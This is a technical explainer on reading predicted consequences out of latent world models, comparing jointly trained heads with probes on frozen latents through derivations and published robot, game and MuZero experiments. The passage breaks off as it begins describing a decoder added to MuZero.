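# Reading a world model's predicted consequences: jointly trained heads and probes on frozen latents

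## World models, latents and two ways to attach a readout

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to simulate actions before taking them. In many current designs, one neural network compresses each camera image into a vector of numbers, called the latent, and another predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Predicting latents takes less computation than predicting full images, but a person can't look at a few hundred numbers and see that a cup is about to fall over.

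Engineers can turn such vectors into named consequences, such as a spill or a dropped object, in two ways. They can train an extra output network together with the world model, or they can finish training the world model first and then fit the extra network to it. The difference is that the extra network's errors change the world model only when the two are trained together.

### A robot with a bottle of rice

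*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a task that shows how all the parts work. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle above a plate. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and the arm must not spill any. A camera on the wrist supplies the observations.

The world model has an *encoder*, which turns an observation o into a latent z, and a *dynamics model*, which takes a latent and an action a and computes the next latent:

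zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = dynamics(zₜ, aₜ)

A hat marks a *predicted latent*, a vector that represents a moment not yet observed. Vectors without a hat are *encoded latents*, which the encoder computed from camera images. The dynamics model can take its own output and the next action as input, and repeating this step produces a chain of predicted latents called a *rollout*. In the rice task, a rollout covers 16 actions, and the robot executes eight of them before it computes a new rollout.

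A *planner* is the procedure that compares rollouts and chooses actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one for a small world model with 15 million weights. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a goal latent. The planner samples many action sequences at random, computes a rollout for each, and scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the goal latent. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The robot then carries out only the first few actions and plans again from a new image, because prediction errors accumulate along a rollout. The rice robot has a simpler arrangement, in which a separate network proposes one action sequence at a time and the world model checks it.

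Training such a model means reducing a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. In LeWorldModel, the main term is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent that the encoder computes once the next image has arrived. If this were the only term, the encoder could give nearly the same latent to every observation, which would make prediction trivially easy but leave the latents with no useful information. This failure is called *collapse*, and Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term that pushes the latents to spread out like a Gaussian cloud. Together, the two terms form the world-model loss, which includes no term specifically about rice.

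### Why read a plan before carrying it out

The planner's cost is a distance between two vectors. It can be used to rank plans, but a person can't tell from a low cost how the arm will get to the goal or what it will knock over on the way. Some designs require only that the latent be useful. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write that the internal state of their system, MuZero, "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

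A person or program that must approve or veto a plan needs its predicted consequences described in terms of the world. A *readout* is any network that maps a latent to something a person can read. Some readouts are decoders, which produce the image a latent represents. Others compute one named quantity. These suit automatic checks better, because a planner may go through thousands of rollouts, too many for a person to watch.

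Kim and colleagues use a readout of the second kind. It gives a probability of failure for each predicted latent in the rollout. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot proceeds; otherwise it switches to a backup plan that a designer prepared in advance. This only helps if the readout works on predicted latents, because a readout applied only to encoded latents could not raise the alarm until the rice was on the plate.

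A readout learns from labelled examples. In the rice task, the label is "failure" whenever more than five grains have visibly left the bottle. The *head loss* measures the mismatch between the readout's output and the label. A "head" is a small output network attached to a larger one.

### One formula with a switch

The head loss can affect the world model through its *gradient*, which lists, for every adjustable weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again. This computation runs backwards from the loss through every operation that contributed to it, from the readout's output to the latent, and from the latent to the weights of the encoder and the dynamics model.

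A *stop-gradient* interrupts this backward pass at a chosen point. Values still pass forward unchanged, but no gradient passes back. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the operation is called "detach", and its result "will never require gradient" (*torch.Tensor.detach*). The tutorial *pytorch detach* gives a numerical example. The gradient of x² + x³ at x = 1 is 5, with 2 from the square and 3 from the cube. With a stop-gradient on the x inside the cube, the expression still equals 2, but its gradient drops to 2, so updates to x ignore the cube.

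Both procedures for attaching a readout then fit into one expression:

total loss = world-model loss + λ × head loss(z̃), where z̃ = c·z + (1 − c)·sg(z)

Here z is the latent, encoded or predicted, sg is the stop-gradient, and z̃ is what the readout receives. The number λ is the *head weight*, which sets how much the head loss counts. The switch c is either 1 or 0. It never alters the value that reaches the readout, because z and sg(z) are the same vector. It alters only what the world model's weights receive in return:

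gradient for the world model = gradient of the world-model loss + c × λ × gradient of the head loss

When c = 1 and λ > 0, the readout is a *joint head*. Each training step updates the encoder and the dynamics model partly to improve prediction and partly to produce latents from which the head can compute its answer.

With c = 0, the readout is a *detached readout*. It trains alongside the world model and adapts as the latent changes, without affecting what the model learns. For example, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains an image decoder with detached gradients for two of the world models it compares, only for visualization.

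A *frozen readout* also has c = 0, but engineers fit it only after they have trained the world model and fixed its weights, so only the head loss remains in the formula. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) follows this order for a model of the game Flappy Bird. So does *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), where one of the frozen readouts classifies whether a robot is holding an object. Fitting the readout later helps because the latent no longer changes, and because people can choose the consequence long after the world model is trained, whereas a joint head needs its labels from the start.

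Setting λ to zero gives the *plain twin*, the same world model trained on the same data without a joint head. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, uses a training loss of this form, a prediction loss plus λ times the error of a linear readout, with λ = 0 as the comparison. His readouts recover quantities such as the height and vertical speed of the bird in Flappy Bird.

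Zahorodnii calls these readouts "linear probes", but they are joint heads, trained together with the network. In interpretability research, a probe is normally trained on a frozen network. *Learning to Fold* (2026) also uses the term for joint heads. It describes a laundry-folding robot whose network outputs actions directly and has prediction heads attached as "a cheap quasi-world model". The heads that judge the current frame are called "linear probes", yet the gradients of all the heads flow into the main network, and the author relies on small head weights to stop them from dominating. The word "probe" is therefore not enough to tell whether a readout is joint or frozen, which depends on whether its gradients flow into the network.

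The head's gradient may also reach some parts of the model and not others. Zahorodnii trains his encoder first and then freezes it, so the gradient reaches only the recurrent network that does the predicting. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, attach a head for object positions and weight its loss separately on encoded and predicted latents. The head's own parameters learn only from encoded latents, because they feared that training it on predicted ones would be unstable, but the loss on predicted latents still changes the world model. A description that says only "we added an auxiliary head" therefore doesn't specify which latents the loss is computed on or which parts of the model it trains.

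### Joint heads in ordinary systems

Existing agents already use jointly trained heads. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined rollouts. Its world-model loss includes a reward head and a head that predicts whether the episode continues, so both heads shape the latent. MuZero trains all its parameters together to match reward, value (the expected future return) and policy (which move to play). The heads for these three quantities supply the whole training signal apart from a penalty on large weights.

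The head weight is also an ordinary setting. PyTorch's Dreamer loss code takes it as an argument, `lambda_reward`, which defaults to 1.

The same network can fall into either category within one system. Dreamer has a critic, a readout that estimates future return. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the standard update cycle detaches the latents before the critic trains on rollouts that start from them, which makes the critic a detached readout. The guide also describes an optional loss that trains the critic on real recorded sequences. With this loss, the latents can stay attached, which lets the critic's errors reach the world model. Whether Dreamer's value estimates come from a joint head therefore depends on the configuration.

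Unlike these built-in heads, a spill head can reshape the latent throughout training without the planner ever using its output. MuZero's planner searches using the predicted rewards and values, so its heads are part of how the system chooses actions. Zhu and colleagues let engineers either discard their head after training or keep it to penalise plans whose rollouts contain a collision.

### Three questions inside the word "faithful"

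People who ask whether a readout gives a faithful view of a world model may mean any of three questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

A readout can recover a consequence only if the latent contains information about it, which has to be checked separately for encoded and predicted latents. For example, an image of rice on a plate shows a spill, but an image of an opaque bottle may give no basis for predicting one. *ATM* (2026) separates the two cases by fitting one readout on frozen latents from real transitions and another on frozen latents from predicted ones. A jointly trained head can add information to the latent because its gradient changes the encoder. A readout on frozen latents can only recover information that is already there, and a failure to recover it may mean only that the readout was too simple or had too few labels.

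A readout can show that a latent contains information without showing that the dynamics model or the planner uses it. Suppose a readout recovers "spill" from a direction in latent space along which the vectors hardly vary. The planner in LeWorldModel sums squared differences over the whole vector, so this direction adds almost nothing to the total, and the planner would choose the same actions if the direction were erased. The readout would be accurate about the latent but misleading as an account of why the robot chose its plan. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) measures content and planning separately, using linear readouts for what the latents contain and task success for whether planning works. Neither way of attaching a readout guarantees use, because a jointly trained head can cause the consequence to be encoded in a part of the latent that nothing else uses,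 and a readout on frozen latents can pick up a correlate that the planner ignores. Testing for use requires intervening on the latent as well as measuring the readout's accuracy.

Origin is the question of whether the model would have represented the consequence without the head. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a collapsed encoder from what they call a lazy one, which gives different latents to different observations but leaves out objects that the task depends on. If engineers attach a joint head for the position of such an object, the trained latent may well contain the position, and the head may report it correctly. That would not be evidence that the plain twin, the same model trained without the head, represents the object. Frozen and detached readouts do provide evidence about origin, because the model they read is the one that training would have produced anyway. With a joint head,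 the only way to find out is to train the plain twin and fit a frozen readout to it.

How much origin should count depends, I think it is fair to say, on which model will run.

A factory operator who installs the robot with its spill head attached wants to know what that robot predicts, and it makes little difference that training the head put the information in the latents. An engineer who wants to know what a training recipe produces by itself, or who has to add an alarm to another laboratory's finished model, needs to study a model trained without a head.

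## How a joint head's gradient changes the latent

Suppose the rice robot has a simple joint head that estimates whether rice has spilled. The head multiplies each number in the latent z by a weight, adds the results into a score w·z, and squashes the score into a probability p between 0 and 1. The label is 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is p − label. If the head computes a probability of 0.3 for an image that shows a spill, the gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so a training step will raise the score.

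The score depends on both the head's weights and the latent, so the backward pass splits:

gradient for the head's weights = (p − label) × z

gradient for the latent = (p − label) × w

A frozen or detached readout uses only the first line. With a joint head, the gradient in the second line also passes back into the encoder, where the chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of the latent with respect to each encoder weight. The update then changes the encoder's weights so that the same image gives a latent slightly further along w. The size of this change depends on the head's error, and its direction depends on the head's current weights. Because all images pass through the same encoder, the update also moves the latents of images unrelated to rice.

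This loss falls as the predicted spill probability gets closer to the label, whether or not any rice has spilled. A loss that rewards a low spill probability would instead fall as that probability dropped, even when rice had spilled.

If the head also reads predicted latents, its error trains the dynamics model too. The error passes back from ẑₜ₊₁ through the dynamics model to zₜ and the encoder. In a rollout of 16 actions, an error at the last step passes back through the dynamics model 16 times before it reaches the encoder. Because the label describes a later moment than the encoder's image, the encoder learns to keep whatever in that image helps to forecast a spill, such as the tilt of the bottle. Engineers can put a stop-gradient on zₜ so that the head trains the dynamics model but not the encoder.

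### Two gradients in one encoder

The encoder's weights receive the sum of two gradients:

gradient for the encoder = g_w + λ g_h

Here g_w comes from the world-model loss and g_h from the head loss. Each is a list with one number per encoder weight, and their dot product measures how they relate. A small training step of size η changes the world-model loss by approximately

−η (|g_w|² + λ g_w·g_h)

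When the dot product g_w·g_h is positive, the head's contribution also improves prediction. When it is negative, the gradients conflict and the head slows the world model's learning. If λ g_w·g_h falls below −|g_w|², the step makes prediction worse. When the dot product is zero, the head's contribution has almost no effect on the world-model loss, at least for small steps. The latent can still change a great deal, because a new fact may enter it along a direction that prediction doesn't depend on.

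As the world model approaches its own optimum during training, g_w shrinks, so a head gradient of unchanged size has more influence on the latent. Training settles where g_w = −λ g_h. At that point, either both gradients are zero, or g_w and λ g_h cancel and the latent is a compromise between the two losses. A g_w that is still far from zero at the end of joint training is a sign that the head has moved the encoder away from what the world-model loss alone would favour. A g_w near zero doesn't show that the head had no effect, since many different latents can have the same world-model loss.

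### One number for two facts

How costly the compromise is depends on how much room the latent has. Let x and y be two independent facts about a scene, such as the position of a bottle and how full it is, each with mean zero and variance 1. The latent is a single number:

z = x cos α + y sin α

At α = 0° it contains only x, and at 90° only y. The best linear estimate of x from z has an expected squared error of sin²α, and the best estimate of y has an error of cos²α. Suppose the world model needs x, with a loss of 4 sin²α, and the head needs y, with a loss of λ cos²α. Then

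total loss = 4 sin²α + λ cos²α = 4 + (λ − 4) cos²α

For λ below 4, the total is smallest when cos²α = 1, so the latent keeps only x. For λ above 4, it keeps only y. At exactly 4, every angle gives the same total. The derivative with respect to α is 4 sin 2α for the world-model loss and −λ sin 2α for the head loss. The switch is sudden because these gradients oppose each other at every angle where they aren't zero.

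At λ = 3.9, the world model predicts perfectly, but the best the head can do is output the average of y. At λ = 4.1, the head predicts y perfectly, but the latent no longer contains x. Someone who checked only the head's accuracy would prefer the second model, even though its world model no longer works.

If the head's target overlaps with x, the latent turns gradually as λ increases. Suppose the target is (x + y)/√2, so x accounts for half of its variance. The best angle satisfies tan 2α = λ/4. At λ = 1, the latent has turned by 7° and the world-model loss has risen from 0 to 0.06. At λ = 4, the angle is 22.5° and the loss is 0.59. A frozen readout on the plain twin would already explain half of this target's variance without raising the world-model loss.

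If the latent has two numbers, it can store x in one and y in the other, and both losses reach zero for every positive λ. Even λ = 5, which erases x from the one-number latent, does no harm here. How much a joint head distorts the world model therefore depends on the latent's spare capacity as well as on λ.

Counting dimensions isn't enough to judge spare capacity in a real world model. Once y is in the latent, a model that predicts latents must also predict y, so if y changes unpredictably, the prediction loss rises even though there was room to store it. LeWorldModel also has a loss term that spreads the latents out in all directions, so a second number probably wouldn't stay unused in the same model trained without the joint head, and y would displace something else.

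### Distinctions that a joint head preserves

A joint head can also protect information that the prediction loss alone would let disappear. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a world model trained with only a head loss and a latent-transition loss, which is the same squared distance as LeWorldModel's main term. Nothing else in the training prevents collapse.

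Their theorem concerns deterministic environments, where the current observation and action determine the next observation. If both losses reach zero, two observations have different latents whenever the head's target differs between them now, or would differ after the same sequence of actions was taken from both.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the encoder gives the same latent for two transparent bottles of rice, one open and one capped. Neither has spilled yet, so the head's label is the same for both. When both bottles are tilted the same way, the dynamics model receives the same input for each and predicts the same next latent. Because the latent-transition loss is zero, these predictions equal the encoded latents of the next images, so those latents are also the same. But only one of the next images shows spilled rice, and the head can't output two different labels for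 one latent, which contradicts a head loss of zero. The latents must therefore have differed before the tilt. If the difference appears only after ten actions, applying the argument backward through each step shows that the initial latents differed.

A label about the present can force the encoder to keep facts that matter only later, such as whether the cap is on a container of rice. The head loss trains the encoder to distinguish spilled from unspilled rice, and the latent-transition loss trains it to keep the earlier information needed to predict that difference.

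With finite data, the guarantee covers only differences that the recorded transitions reveal. If nobody tilted a capped bottle while collecting the data, the model can give capped and uncapped bottles the same latent and still have zero loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that the observation doesn't contain.

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem with small images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object. The objects' shape and colour stay fixed within an episode, but their positions change at every step. The joint head predicts a reward that is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

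The theorem predicts at least nine groups of latents, even though the reward has only two values. For example, images with six and seven objects both have a reward of 0, but after two removals the first has four objects and a reward of 1, while the second has five objects and a reward of 0. The latents did form nine clusters, one per object count. Training with the latent-transition loss alone collapsed them into a single cluster. Training the encoder with the reward loss alone produced three groups: zero to two objects, three to five, and six to eight. The reward-only comparison isn't perfectly matched, because that model needed a lower learning rate to converge.

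They also trained an image decoder as a detached readout. On the reward-trained model, the decoder couldn't recover the objects' shape, colour or position. When they replaced the reward with 256 random linear combinations of the pixels, the latents no longer grouped by count, but the decoder recovered the positions and some of the colour and shape. The joint head's target thus affected what another readout could recover. An engineer who trains a world model with one head and later fits readouts for other consequences on the frozen latents may find that the encoder has discarded the information they need.

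The theorem guarantees that the encoder doesn't merge observations that differ in the relevant sense, but not that it merges equivalent ones. During training, the compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and the published plots show them at their most compact. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum distance between the latents of differing observations, so a difference could be too small to affect a planner that measures distances.

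It also assumes that both losses can reach zero together, which is impossible with the one-number latent above. The increase from one cluster to nine probably overstates what a head would add to a model like LeWorldModel, which already has protection against collapse.

### When the future is uncertain

The theorem's assumption of a deterministic environment matters. If an action can have several outcomes, a dynamics model that computes a single latent and trains on squared error learns to predict their average, but a head may need something different.

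Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analysed this problem in value-aware models, which, like MuZero, train the dynamics model so that the value readout gives the right result on predicted latents. Many later systems add a latent-prediction loss to stabilise training. Here the readout supplies the main loss and latent prediction the additional one, the reverse of the spill example, but the gradients still add up in the same way.

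The two losses share an optimum only if the average value of the possible next latents equals the value of the average latent. Voelcker and colleagues say this requires the value to be an affine function of the latent, meaning a weighted sum of the latent's numbers plus a constant.

A small example shows how the added loss shifts the optimum. A bottle falls to the left or the right with equal probability, and the next latent is −1 or +1. A fixed readout computes harm as z², so the harm is 1 either way. The average latent is 0, which would represent an upright bottle, and its harm is 0. For a predicted latent ẑ, the readout's loss is (ẑ² − 1)². The average squared distance to the two possible latents is ẑ² + 1. If the second loss has weight μ, the total is

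(ẑ² − 1)² + μ (ẑ² + 1)

For μ below 2, the minimum is at ẑ² = 1 − μ/2. Without the latent-prediction loss (μ = 0), the predicted harm is correct. At μ = 1 it is half the true value, and at μ = 2 or above it is zero, although the bottle is certain to fall.

In a deterministic environment this conflict disappears, because the average of a single outcome is that outcome. The encoder could also learn a latent in which harm is affine, but Voelcker and colleagues caution that this can be difficult and may make predictions unstable in complex environments. The shifted optimum also doesn't rule out using the added loss. In their experiments with simulated humanoids, one value-aware loss achieved non-trivial performance only after they added latent prediction.

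Some dynamics models sample random latents to represent different possible futures instead of averaging them, but squared error then introduces another bias. Suppose a tilt causes a spill half the time. A good model would sample spill latents half the time, and the head would output 1 for these and 0 for the others. Since the samples are independent of what happens, the head would be wrong half the time, with an average squared error of 0.5. If every latent instead encoded something between a spill and no spill, the head could always output 0.5, and the error would drop to 0.25. The loss therefore favours a model that blends the two futures into one.

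Voelcker and colleagues prove more generally that a value-aware loss on sampled latents equals the intended loss plus the variance of the readout's output across samples. They correct the loss by estimating that variance from at least two samples and subtracting it. The correction clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on simulated dogs. A joint squared-error head on sampled latents is therefore risky for an engineer who wants to see the range of outcomes a world model predicts, because the head's average output can be right while the variety in the rollouts disappears.

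### Heads added to a trained network

Engineers often add a head to a trained network and then continue training both. The gradient for the latent is (p − label) × w, where p is the head's prediction and w is its weights. A new head starts with random weights, so the first updates push the latent in directions unrelated to the consequence.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is the standard analysis of this problem. It concerns image classifiers, so it applies to world models only by analogy. An example that can be solved by hand is enough to show its central idea.

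Let the right answer be x₁ + x₂, and suppose a pretrained network already computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In all the new training examples, x₂ is 0. If the engineer freezes the feature and trains only the head, v rises to 1 and the answer is right for every input. If both parts train, b₁ changes along with v, but b₂ receives no gradient because x₂ is always 0. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1. That gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then gets every training example right, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is not, its answer is about a fifth too small.

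Fine-tuning changes the features along directions present in the new data and leaves the others unchanged, so the head no longer fits both the changed and unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For two-layer linear networks, they prove a lower bound on the error outside the training data that holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound grows with the distance between the head's initial weights and the ideal ones.

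Their experiments follow the same pattern. On images that resembled the training data, training the whole model gave an average accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for training only a head on frozen features. On ten tests with images that differed from the training data, such as photographs after training on sketches, the head on frozen features did better, averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3%. Training the whole model still did better on the two of these datasets that were closest to the training data.

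As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting the head to frozen features first and only then training the whole network. In the example above, this sets v to 1 while b₁ is still 1. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing. In their experiments, this procedure scored 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, and the features moved 10 to 100 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning.

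Later work has made probe-first training look like a less general remedy. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a network that has all but one of the features a new task needs. A head fitted to the frozen features compensates for the missing one by giving the others the wrong weights. When the whole network trains, these weights have to change, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 known features and one new one, probe-first training delayed this distortion but ended with about as much of it as ordinary fine-tuning.

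Two alternatives preserved the old features in that simulation: a much higher learning rate for the head than for the layers below, and a penalty for moving those layers away from their pretrained weights. Both took more training to reach their best performance. The simulation used a toy network, but consequence heads are often trained in the same situation, where the latent lacks information the head needs. If the latent already contained enough information about spills, a frozen readout would be enough, and engineers would have little reason to let the head's gradient through. They are most likely to let it through when some of that information is missing, and fitting the head first protects the old features least in that case.

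The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained network. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show for a simple class of linear networks that the relative scale of the initial weights in different layers affects whether fine-tuning can reuse old features, refine them, or both. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with frozen probes on networks that process electrical recordings of the brain. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It reduced accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions for one network, EEGPT, but improved it in 19 of 25 for another, CBraMod. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but doesn't test whether training the probe first prevents them, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

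### Evidence from robot policies

The closest evidence for late-added heads in robotics comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They don't predict future latents, so this is again an analogy. Many attach a new action network, the "action expert", to a pretrained vision and language network, the "backbone". *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from a randomly initialised expert can harm the backbone's training, and proposes blocking them with a stop-gradient. It says this makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly.

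An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, tested a head closer to a spill head. It predicts where in the image the gripper will next make contact, and its loss is added to the robot's main training loss. When they let the head's gradient into the backbone, average success in simulation was 85.5%, against 93.1% without a head. The robot still succeeded every time on the tasks that test object recognition, but did far worse where it had to work out the goal from the instruction. A stop-gradient prevented this damage. The size of the damage is uncertain because the comparison uses one simulated benchmark and one random seed, and the damaged model came from a preliminary configuration.

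Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, found the opposite in several settings. They independently varied whether the action expert's gradient reaches the backbone and whether the backbone also learns to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. Letting the gradient through reduced the error of predicted driving trajectories by roughly a quarter when the backbone wasn't trained on the tokens. When it was, the gradient made little difference to that error, although it still improved simulated driving if the backbone and action expert trained together from the start. The two training signals seem to partly substitute for each other, so the gradient helps most when the backbone has no other source of information about the target.

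They also trained some experts against a frozen backbone before joint training, much like the probe-first remedy. With action tokens and the expert's gradient reaching the backbone, the simulated car covered about 63% of its route on average after this staged training, compared with 70% when both networks trained together from the start. However, the staged version had a third fewer joint training steps, and each condition had only one training run.

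The difference between the two groups' results may come from what the added network predicts. Hancock and colleagues' action expert learns the robot's main task, so a backbone that suits the expert also suits the robot. An and colleagues' contact head learns a side task, and its gradient can improve the contact map but weaken the model's handling of the instruction. Hancock and colleagues also kept training the backbone on images and text in every condition, which may have protected its earlier abilities. A spill head resembles the contact head because predicting spills is not the world model's main task. But the results on missing signals probably apply to it too, so its gradient should add most when no other loss has put information about spills into the latent. That is also when the jointly trained model will differ most from its twin trained without the head.

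## Measured effects of joint heads on prediction and planning

To test whether a joint head helps a world model, harms it or makes no difference, researchers compare a model trained with the head to an otherwise identical model trained without it. Most of these comparisons use games or simulated robots.

### Flappy Bird with distance sensors

In Flappy Bird, the player makes a falling bird flap to steer it through the gaps between pipes. Zahorodnii's network receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 180 directions, rather than images of the game. A frozen encoder compresses these distances into eight numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then predicts a probability distribution for the eight numbers at the next step. The joint head is linear and computes the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation from this memory.

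The training data were 10,000 games played by an expert program that occasionally acted at random. For each head weight λ from 0 to 64, Zahorodnii trained 20 networks with different random initializations. The next-step prediction loss fell as λ rose, on both the training games and new ones. It was still falling at 64, so no tested weight harmed prediction.

A likely reason is that the bird's height and speed largely determine what its sensors will measure next. The gradients of the head loss and the prediction loss would then point in mostly the same direction, although Zahorodnii didn't measure this. A head trained on a quantity unrelated to later measurements would be a harder test.

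With λ = 64, a network with the head predicted about as well as a plain network, one without the head, of twice the size. Training was also more stable with the head. Among networks with 256 memory units, 62.5% of those with the head completed 500 passes through the data without diverging, compared with 10% of plain networks. For 128 units, the figures were 30% and 7.5%. Because so few plain networks completed 500 passes, the size comparison at that point may depend on only a few networks, but Zahorodnii found the same advantage after 250 passes.

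He also measured how quickly predictions drift when the network stops receiving sensor data and takes its own predictions as input, as it would in a rollout. The error grew more slowly in networks trained with the head if the cut-off came while the bird was flying from one pair of pipes to the next, but not if it came as the bird passed through the first pair. Zahorodnii suggests that the game is less predictable at that point. The result is therefore less useful for a collision alarm, which matters most near an obstacle.

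After training, he fitted linear readouts for game quantities that the head had not been trained on. On plain networks, these readouts did no better than on an untrained network. They did better on networks trained with λ = 64, though this comparison used only four networks per condition. The plain networks show that learning to predict had not made these quantities readable, though someone who studied only the jointly trained networks might conclude that it had.

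This seems to conflict with the counting experiment of Yu and colleagues, in which a joint head for a narrow reward left the latent without the objects' shape, colour or position. The results may differ because training their head could also change the encoder. Zahorodnii's encoder was frozen, so training the head couldn't stop any sensor information from reaching the recurrent network.

His study covers one game and involves no planner, so it leaves open whether better predictions would have led to better actions.

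### An encoder that leaves out the controlled ball

Zhu and colleagues measured planning with LeWorldModel, which they trained on a task where the agent must bring a red ball to a target without touching white balls that bounce around by themselves. The red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The model's latents didn't collapse, but the planner reached the target in only about 1% of trials.

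To find out why, they took pairs of images and compared the distance between the two latents with the distance each ball had moved. With one white ball in the scene, the rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. They call this failure to encode the red ball's movement a lazy encoder. The planner compares latents by distance, so it cannot distinguish better action sequences from worse ones if moving the red ball barely changes the latent.

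Neither part of LeWorldModel's loss prevents this. One term spreads the latents out, and the white ball's motion provides enough variation to satisfy it. The other term requires the next latent to be predictable, and a ball that bounces off walls is fairly predictable. The encoder was still lazy when Zhu and colleagues tried VISReg, a newer version of the spreading term.

Their remedy is a two-layer joint head that predicts the balls' bounding boxes in a coded form. The white balls look identical, so any numbering of them is arbitrary, and a head that predicted numbered balls could be marked wrong for swapping two of them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with the "spectral target" of the paper's title, which adds up sines and cosines of the identical balls' box coordinates. The sum stays the same when two balls swap places.

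The table gives planning success with three white balls and on two standard robot tasks. In Push-T the robot pushes a T-shaped block, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

| Training | Three white balls | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 1.1% | 91.2% | 66.4% |
| Head loss on encoded latents | 73.6% | 94.4% | 69.6% |
| Head loss on encoded and predicted latents | 81.2% | 95.2% | 70.0% |

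Most of the gain in the ball task comes from the loss on encoded latents, which trains the encoder directly. The loss on predicted latents, which also trains the dynamics model, adds another 7.6 percentage points. The plain model's success rate on this task is 1.1% in this comparison and 2.7% elsewhere in the paper, so it nearly always fails in both. These plans were four steps long. With eight-step plans, the success rate was 29.4% with the head and zero without it.

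The gains on the two robot tasks are much less certain. Each figure comes from 250 trials, so the improvement is ten trials on Push-T and nine on Cube. The five random seeds affect only the planning trials, and retraining the same model might change the result by as much. The difference on the ball task is too large for such variation to plausibly explain.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted readouts to the frozen latents, which shows what the head added. With one white ball, a linear readout's estimates of the red ball's position correlated with the true position at 0.16 on the plain model and 0.997 on the model trained with the head. A nonlinear readout did no better on the plain model, so its latents seem not to have encoded the position at all.

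On Push-T, the head reduced the linear readout's squared error for the full state from 0.057 to 0.030. A nonlinear readout was about equally accurate with and without the head, at 0.0058 and 0.0055. The plain model therefore already had the information, and the head mainly made it easier to read linearly, whereas in another environment the same training recipe added information that the plain model lacked.

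With three white balls, however, the head raised the linear readout's squared error for their positions from 0.16 to 0.26. With one white ball, the error doubled but remained small. One would expect this if the balls share limited space in the latent. With six white balls, the plain model had encoded hardly any of them, and the head improved the readout of their positions too.

### How the head's design changes the result

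Small changes to the head loss could undo the benefit. In one variant, Zhu and colleagues used another common method for handling identical objects, pairing each predicted box with a true one to minimize the total error. Success with three white balls fell to 1.7% when they repeated the pairing for every frame and to 2.6% when they fixed it for each short clip, compared with 76.8% with no pairing and no spectral sum.

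More detailed labels didn't necessarily help. With three white balls, a head that predicted each object's position, velocity and rotation led to 55.0% success, compared with 81.2% for a head that predicted simple bounding boxes. Adding small random errors to the boxes reduced success only to 75.9%, so the labels don't have to be perfect.

Zhu and colleagues kept the head shallow because they noticed that laziness returned with slightly deeper ones. They give no figures for this, but a plausible explanation is that a deeper head can compute the red ball's position even when the latent encodes it weakly or in a complicated way. The head's loss and gradient would then become small before the encoder had made the position affect distances between latents much. The head would predict the position correctly, but the planner, which compares those distances, would still fail. If this is right, the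 head's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has helped the planner, and a more powerful joint head may change the world model less.

In the experiments described so far, the planner did not use the head's output. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept a head that predicts ball positions and penalized rollouts in which the predicted balls overlap. With three white balls and 50,000 training episodes, the share of trials without a collision rose from 86.0% to 92.9%. Overall success rose only from 63.6% to 66.2%, partly because the red ball ended up slightly further from its target on average. The improvement in the main experiment was much larger and came from the head's gradient.

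### MuZero with a decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added an image decoder to MuZero to see what its latents contain. They trained MuZero on five games, with and without the decoder.

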